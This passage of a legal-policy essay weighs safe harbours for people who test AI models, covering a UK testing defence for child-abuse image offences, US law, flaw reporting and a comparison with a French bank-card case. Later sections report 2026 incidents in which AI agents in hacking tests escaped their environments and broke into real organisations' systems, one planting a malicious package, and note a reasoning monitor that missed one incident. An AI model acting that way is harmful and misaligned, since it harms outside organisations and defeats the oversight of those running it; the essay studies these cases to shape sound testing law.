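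The government also promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design the safeguards. The experts are to consider how to protect sensitive data, prevent illegal images from leaking and support the researchers who have to look at them. In a House of Lords debate, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson promised "rigorous oversight" of the testing (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

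Section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* brought the power to make these regulations into force on 29 June 2026, two months after the Act became law. Testers will have a defence only after the minister has made the regulations, with Parliament's approval, and has authorised those testers. It is unclear whether the minister had made any regulations by late 2026, so a tester should not rely on the Act alone.

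Parliament votes on the regulations but not on each tester. The Home Office argued that choosing testers and setting their conditions was essentially administrative, and that it needed to approve new testers quickly. This is sensible for a technical scheme, but it gives the minister considerable discretion over who may examine a company's model.

An authorised tester would have a defence only to the offences listed in section 112. Unauthorised access is not on the list, and the defence does not override a provider's terms. If a charity tested a company's model without the company's consent, the company could still close the charity's account, and the charity might be charged with unauthorised access. An outsider may therefore need permission from both the government and the provider, while a company testing its own model needs it only from the government.

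The list also omits a new offence, created by the same Act, of possessing realistic pornographic images of sexual activity involving someone who is, or pretends to be, under 16. Once that offence takes effect, it might cover a tester's results too. The tester could claim a legitimate reason for having the image, but would have to prove it. The minister can close this gap by adding the offence to the list.

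The scheme does not require companies to test. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, the Internet Watch Foundation welcomed the new power but called for compulsory tests before release, because permitting tests "is not the same as requiring them". An MP asked the government in January 2026 to consider making tests mandatory. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that "no option is off the table", which did not commit the government to any action.

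### American law

American law differs from British law partly because the US Constitution protects free speech more strongly. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on sexual images that only appeared to show children, because it covered material that was neither obscene nor made by abusing a child. Federal law can still apply to altered images of identifiable children and obscene images of invented ones. The difference still matters to investigators. In *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, Gullon-Scott (2026) argues that one American ruling on AI-generated images would fail in Britain.

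Federal law has no general exception for safety testing. People charged with possessing abuse images have a defence if they had fewer than three and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This could help someone who came across an image by accident. It is poorly suited to deliberate testing, because measuring how often a safeguard fails means repeating the test, and a tester who ends up with three images loses the defence.

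An AI company's promise of safe harbour would not solve this problem, because it cannot protect testers from criminal liability. It is unclear whether Congress is considering anything like the British testing defence.

### Reporting a flaw without sending the evidence

A person can also find such a flaw by accident. Suppose Elena is checking an image model for racial bias, and one of the results looks like an illegal image of a child. She would normally save the image and send it to the company with the prompt that produced it, but keeping or sending this one could be another offence.

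Reporting forms rarely explain how to handle illegal material. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems for FLARE-AI and marked only one, the AI Incident Database's, as giving guidance on child sexual abuse material. They also noted that Google's bounty programme directs researchers to a separate process for reporting illegal content. The child-safety experts they consulted warned that people filing a report might accidentally distribute illegal images.

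Longpre and colleagues' form asks at the start whether the flaw involves such material, real or artificial. If so, it directs the person to the appropriate authorities and keeps the report out of the usual process. This should stop Elena from attaching the image and sending it to several companies at once, but it does not protect her from prosecution for what is already on her computer. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a better form leaves difficult questions about researchers' liability open.

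### The comparison with Humpich's forged cards

Humpich's demonstration was also an offence because counterfeiting a card was a crime regardless of any unauthorised access. Similarly, a tester who is authorised to use an image model may still commit an offence by producing an illegal image with it.

The card group could probably have authorised a test card, but a model provider has no comparable authority over images of child abuse. Even if the provider invited the tester, paid for the work and provided the computer, the image could still be illegal.

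Humpich could also have made much of his case lawfully by showing the card group the two prime factors of its key, which any mathematician could have checked by multiplying them. A tester cannot calculate on paper what an image model will draw, so it is harder to find a lawful substitute for this kind of test than for Humpich's cards. The results also do more harm if they leak. The banks could cancel a key or refuse a forged card, but nobody can be sure of recalling an image once other people have copied it.

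### A general defence or named testers

Parliament could instead have created a general defence for anyone who tests in good faith. The 2026 Act contains several defences that people can use without asking for permission first:

| Conduct | What the defendant must prove | Permission needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Possessing pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation | A legitimate reason for having the image | No |
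| Making or possessing a tool built to create child abuse images | The purpose was to prevent, detect or investigate crime | No |
| Making or supplying a tool for fake intimate images | All reasonable steps to stop people using it without the subject's consent | No |
| Producing prohibited material while testing technology | Whatever the regulations require of an authorised tester | Yes |

The second defence matters to people who study models that offenders have modified. Possessing such a model will be an offence punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the model never produces an image. As of August 2026, the government had not yet brought this offence into force. The French law of 2001 on card-forgery tools was similar but had no exception for research. A British researcher could argue that studying the model helps to prevent crime, but this defence covers only the model, not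 the images it produces.

The main advantage of a general defence is that testers would not need approval from a minister, who might prefer large organisations or be reluctant to upset an important company. Someone who suspected a problem in a popular app could investigate at once. The defence could also cover people like Elena, who was testing for something else and so had no reason to apply for permission.

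But the tester would learn only afterwards whether the defence applied. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), a case about an academic who had downloaded indecent images of children, the English High Court held that whether research is a legitimate reason depends on the facts of each case, and that courts may be sceptical. Such scepticism is reasonable because an offender can falsely claim to be doing research, just as a card forger can.

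Prior authorisation settles whether a test is legal before anyone makes an image. The government can check who the testers are, where they will keep the results and when they will delete them. False claims of research are also easier to reject, because a court only has to check whether the defendant had an authorisation. A few well-equipped organisations could probably test the most widely used models, so the public would lose less from excluding everyone else than it would in ordinary security research, where many outsiders look for many different flaws.

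Authorisation is the better choice for deliberate tests of this kind, provided that the minister approves some testers who are independent of the AI companies. It should come with a narrow defence for people who produce an illegal image by accident, stop immediately, share it only with the authorities and report what happened.

The argument for authorisation is much weaker for most other tests of AI models. A biased answer or an ordinary jailbreak is usually legal to possess, so the government has less reason to control who obtains one. Requiring a minister's approval for those tests too would protect few victims and take away much of the researchers' independence.

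## What differs when the system belongs to a model provider

Most tests of AI models produce nothing illegal. How far Humpich's case supports protecting testers depends partly on how a model provider's position differs from the card group's. Several differences make protection easier to justify than it was in 1998, but AI agents can act on other people's systems, which makes it harder.

### Accounts, logs and downloaded models

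Humpich studied his second-hand terminal at home, and the card group knew nothing about it until he contacted them. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and anyone testing it sends every prompt through an account. The provider can log the prompts, block some of them and close the account during the test.

A provider's control over its system strengthens the case for a promise not to sue, because the provider can still stop a test that becomes dangerous. The card group had no such power over Humpich. A provider's logs can also settle factual disputes by showing what a tester typed and when, whereas accounts still differ on how many ticket books Humpich bought. Testers should keep their own copies, since the provider holds the originals.

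The same control also strengthens the case for protecting accounts. Longpre and colleagues point out that conversations with a chatbot are private, so outsiders cannot study it by watching the public use it, as they can with social media posts. A tester who loses access has few other ways to examine the product. Even with an account, testers may be unable to tell whether a filter, the model or the user interface stopped an answer. A provider can also change or retire a model before anyone has repeated the test.

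Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model on their own machine. Testing such a copy resembles Humpich's work on his terminal, but a charge of unauthorised access would be hard to sustain. The Paris court treated the terminal as part of the card network because its purpose was to take payments for that network, whereas a downloaded model need not be connected to its developer. The tester also has no account that the developer could close. The licence may still restrict what the tester does, but these testers need much less protection from the developer.

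Downloaded models are only a partial substitute for hosted ones. Longpre and colleagues say that researchers choosing between the two prefer to test products with millions of users, because flaws in them pose an immediate risk. But rigorous work often requires access to a model's internal calculations, or to the version from before its safety training, and providers of hosted models rarely give either. A test of a downloaded model also cannot show how well another company's filters work.

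### Harm from an answer and harm from a payment

Humpich used his false cards to get metro tickets, which caused a tiny loss to the metro, which had not agreed to the test. When a tester gets a model to give a forbidden answer, it usually appears only on the tester's screen and takes nothing from anyone. Unless it produces illegal images or other customers' records, the test itself therefore tends to do less harm than Humpich's demonstration did, which strengthens the case for protecting it.

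Publishing a flaw in an AI model can be more dangerous than publishing one in a bank card system. A forger with the banks' old key could make only the smaller purchases that terminals approved offline, and the banks could eventually replace the cards. If a jailbreak reliably produced instructions for making a biological weapon, nobody could limit the damage in a similar way. This weakens the case for an unconditional right to publish, but it doesn't justify punishing people for testing.

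Keeping some flaws secret does more harm than publishing them. Ravi, the pharmacist who found a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose, would protect patients by warning them at once, because they could stop relying on its advice. His warning would do little to help an attacker. A safe harbour should distinguish between flaws that hurt ordinary users and flaws that someone has to exploit deliberately, because a single confidentiality rule would delay warnings that users need.

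### Repairs that only partly work

The banks knew that a longer key would fix their cards, but replacing millions of cards and updating the terminals was difficult. A model provider, by contrast, can quickly change a hosted model for every user, but it may not know whether the change has worked. Safeguards have improved, but by the end of 2025 British government testers could still find some way to bypass them in every leading model they had tried.

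Some of the best recent evidence on partial repair concerns a related problem, models that take reckless actions during a task. After several of its models had broken into real systems during tests, Anthropic built a simulated version of one incident. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could not find a single cause in its training. It thinks new training exercises explain the improvement, but it is cautious about applying results from a simulation to the real world. The improvement is large, but a 30% failure rate would not count as a repair for a bank whose terminals accepted forged cards.

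Providers can also add filters outside the model, which may be quicker than retraining it. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth, and that another set would have blocked two. But a filter can fail for some of the same reasons as the model. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the most serious incident, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true.

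These limits strengthen the case for protecting outside testers, because somebody has to check each repair. Humpich's discovery could be verified by multiplying two numbers once, but a jailbreak has to be tested repeatedly, with different wording and on later versions of the model. If the provider closes the finder's account after the first report, it loses the person best able to check whether the repair worked.

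The card group's key protected only its own cards, so one organisation could decide on the repair. A jailbreak, by contrast, may work on several companies' models, and a developer that has released a model's weights cannot recall downloaded copies. This weakens the case for rules that bar the finder from telling anyone except one provider.

### What a publication deadline can achieve

The usual 90-day wait before publication, or 30 business days in the European code, gives an owner time to repair a flaw before attackers read about it. This works well for a badly configured server, but a jailbreak that has no complete repair may be as dangerous after the wait as before it. Yet if the finder has to wait for a complete repair, the provider can prevent publication indefinitely.

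The rules should probably treat the finding and the prompt that proves it differently. When the deadline expires, the tester could publish the kind of flaw, the models it affects, how often the prompt works and how each provider responded. The tester would keep the prompt itself private for as long as it still worked and could cause serious harm. An independent coordinator should decide when it can be released, since the provider has a commercial interest in that decision.

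The main objection is that readers could not check a result without the prompt. The coordinator could give the prompt to a few other researchers and publish whether they reproduced the result. Even a general description might help a skilled attacker, so the most dangerous findings would need more caution. The CERT Coordination Center's 2002 note on French bank cards is a precedent for publishing without the owner's cooperation. It appeared 149 days after the centre notified the card group.

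Anthropic's own disclosures show that a short deadline can lead to mistakes. The company found three break-ins by its models on 24 July 2026, told the affected organisations it could reach on 27 July, and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. It described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour fits what their developers intend. In its later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that view after studying the models' reasoning more closely, and it reported a fourth incident that its first search had missed. Early publication was still useful because it warned other companies to check their own tests. An outside tester who publishes quickly will make mistakes too, and a safe harbour should cover honest mistakes that the tester corrects.

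### Agents that reach someone else's system

An AI agent can browse the web, run programs and log in to services, so testing one can affect people unconnected to the tester or the provider. This happened repeatedly in 2026, mostly in tests that AI companies or their contractors ran.

In July, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of several models with some safeguards switched off. The models broke out of a closed test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert by Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), puts the attack at about 17,000 actions in under two days. OpenAI learned of the attack only from Hugging Face, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

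Anthropic's incidents began in exercises built by an outside testing firm, Irregular, in which a model had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but the connection had been left open by mistake. None of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack.

In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic later replayed parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

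Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database. In a third exercise, an internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. In most of Anthropic's replays, it continued. The fourth incident, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

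Meta then became the third company to report a similar incident, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Irregular had been running the test for Meta. Meta said a "misconfiguration" had let the model reach the internet (Ortutay, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026).

The British government's testers, by contrast, had allowed internet access on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The most serious was one agent's attempt to insert harmful code into open-source software, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's count of 19 such instances in 122 attempts at two exercises. The attacks failed,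 and the institute knew of no real harm. They took place from 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

| Organisation testing | How the agents got online | Result outside the test | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They exploited a flaw in the software linking the test to the internet | They broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | A testing firm's environment was open by mistake | They broke into several organisations | Anthropic, in a later review |
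| Meta | The same firm's test had a misconfiguration | A model exploited a flaw in another company's service | Unclear |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute allowed it | They tried to attack people and organisations | The institute |

These incidents are the best reason to limit a safe harbour. OpenAI can permit a test of its own model, but it cannot permit the model to enter Hugging Face's systems, just as the card group could not give away the metro's tickets. The affected organisations had made testers no promises, and two of Anthropic's victims had not noticed the intrusion. A model provider's promise should cover only what happens between the tester and the provider's system, and leave outsiders free to claim for their losses.

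The incidents also suggest conditions that a safe harbour for agent tests could set. Anthropic thought that checking every route to the internet before the test and watching the logs during it could have prevented its incidents or revealed them sooner. It also thought that a prompt listing the permitted targets might have been enough to keep the models offline. A safe harbour could require these precautions, and require testers to stop immediately and warn anyone affected if a test goes wrong. A careful tester could meet these conditions without a large organisation, although continuous monitoring would be tiring for one person, since each of Anthropic's test runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

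### Legal consequences for the companies

Most of the known legal action has been against OpenAI, and all of it has been civil or investigative. In August, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena for information (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A public interest law group sued in September (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that OpenAI considered the suit meritless.

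California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company created a public nuisance (a harm to the public at large) and broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading people about its testing. The state wants an injunction and $2,500 for each violation. According to Stanciuc, the complaint also states that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

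Hugging Face had the most obvious reason to sue, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, had no plans to, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The card group, by contrast, filed a complaint against Humpich while it was still talking to him.

The FBI had announced no criminal investigation by 24 September, according to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026). It is unclear whether prosecutors have opened one since. FBI Director Kash Patel suggested to senators that the bureau would concentrate on people who created models in order to commit crimes.

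The main obstacle to a prosecution is intent. *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, published on the website Above the Law, argued that people would go to prison if they did what the models had done. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) agreed that a human who knowingly broke in like this would be committing a crime, but thought the question was harder when an agent did it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes intentional access, and the companies had tried, however badly, to keep their agents in a closed environment.

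Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could get round this with a CFAA provision that mentions recklessness. They argue that a company which switches off a capable model's safeguards and leaves it a route to the internet may be disregarding a known risk. But the provision they quote applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer and then recklessly causes damage, so the prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to its company.

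Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld a CFAA conviction over a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers. The program caused damage without further instructions from its creator, Robert Morris. The comparison is useful but imperfect because Morris released the program to spread through other people's computers, while the companies wanted their agents to stay where they were.

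The law firm Mishcon de Reya saw a possible gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act and asked whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system capable of real harm should be an offence. Such an offence could apply to independent testers as well as companies, so Parliament would need to define the precautions a careful tester must take.

### How an individual would have fared

Suppose Nadia, the software engineer, wants to know whether an AI agent will break into a pharmacy's computer system if asked. She downloads a model and sets up a fictional pharmacy's system on her own computer. She instructs the agent to find a hidden file there, but forgets to disconnect the computer from the internet. A real pharmacy has the same name, and overnight the agent enters its system and copies some customers' records.

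In theory, Nadia has the same defence as Anthropic. She intended to attack only her own machine, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that she intentionally accessed the real pharmacy. The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research should also help her, though a prosecutor might doubt that she had designed the test to avoid harm. A safe harbour from the model's developer would not protect her against the pharmacy.

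In practice, Nadia would probably be worse off than Anthropic. Anthropic could show investigators a long record of similar tests, with staff and contractors to explain them. Nadia would have a laptop containing strangers' medical records and an instruction to break into a pharmacy of that name. Police might well search her home before anyone worked out that it was an accident. Anthropic could also offer the organisations help with repairs, and it hired METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate. Nadia could apologise and delete the records, but she might not be able to pay for a lawyer or compensate the pharmacy.

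If the tester woke up, saw what the agent was doing and let it continue, a prosecutor could argue that the access had become intentional. Her defence would be stronger if she slept through the night. The law on intent can therefore favour testers who fail to watch their agents. A good safe harbour would correct this by requiring supervision and protecting a tester who stops the agent and reports the accident promptly.

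Federal enforcement could make an individual's position worse. A June 2026 executive order directed the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to enter computers illegally. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce a safeguard, who approved it and what they did to contain the risk. An individual would be wise to keep a similar record in a notebook. It is unclear whether any individual has faced charges over a test agent that escaped.

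Nadia's accident would still differ from Humpich's conduct, because he chose to use false cards at the metro and she would not have chosen to enter the real pharmacy. This helps explain why he could receive a suspended prison sentence over a few ticket books, while companies whose models took live data had faced no announced criminal investigation by late September. The difference in treatment is less arbitrary than it seems from the amounts of harm alone, although the companies' wealth and political importance may also have helped them.

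### Providers as sellers and judges

Like the card group, a model provider sells the product, receives reports of its flaws and decides how to treat the people who send them. Providers want outsiders to find flaws because fixing them improves the product, but a published flaw may drive customers away. French merchants who wanted to accept bank cards could hardly avoid the card group, while a company that loses confidence in one AI model can often switch to another. Providers therefore have more reason than the card group both to fix a flaw and to keep it secret.

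Model providers have a mixed recent record on disclosure. Anthropic reported break-ins that two of the affected organisations had not noticed, and later replaced its account of its models' behaviour with a less favourable one. The card group never volunteered anything comparable. But Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and it chose which transcripts to publish, withholding most of them to protect the affected organisations. Its agreement with METR partly addresses this problem by giving the investigators wide access to transcripts and staff.

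California alleges that OpenAI answered a subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI says in its defence that it has published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, and has notified the organisations affected. The court has not decided who is right. If California's account is accurate, even a subpoena produced few internal records, and an uninvited tester cannot issue one.

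Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals whether a company has softened or withheld an unfavourable result. Uninvited testers can check at least some of a provider's claims by testing the product. This strengthens the case for protecting them and for letting someone other than the provider judge whether they acted in good faith.

Providers may soon need similar leniency for their own tests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI laboratories were asking for a "liability exemption", which he opposed. If Congress did excuse some accidents in testing, an outsider who had isolated the test, watched the agent and reported the accident at once would have as strong a claim to be excused as the companies.
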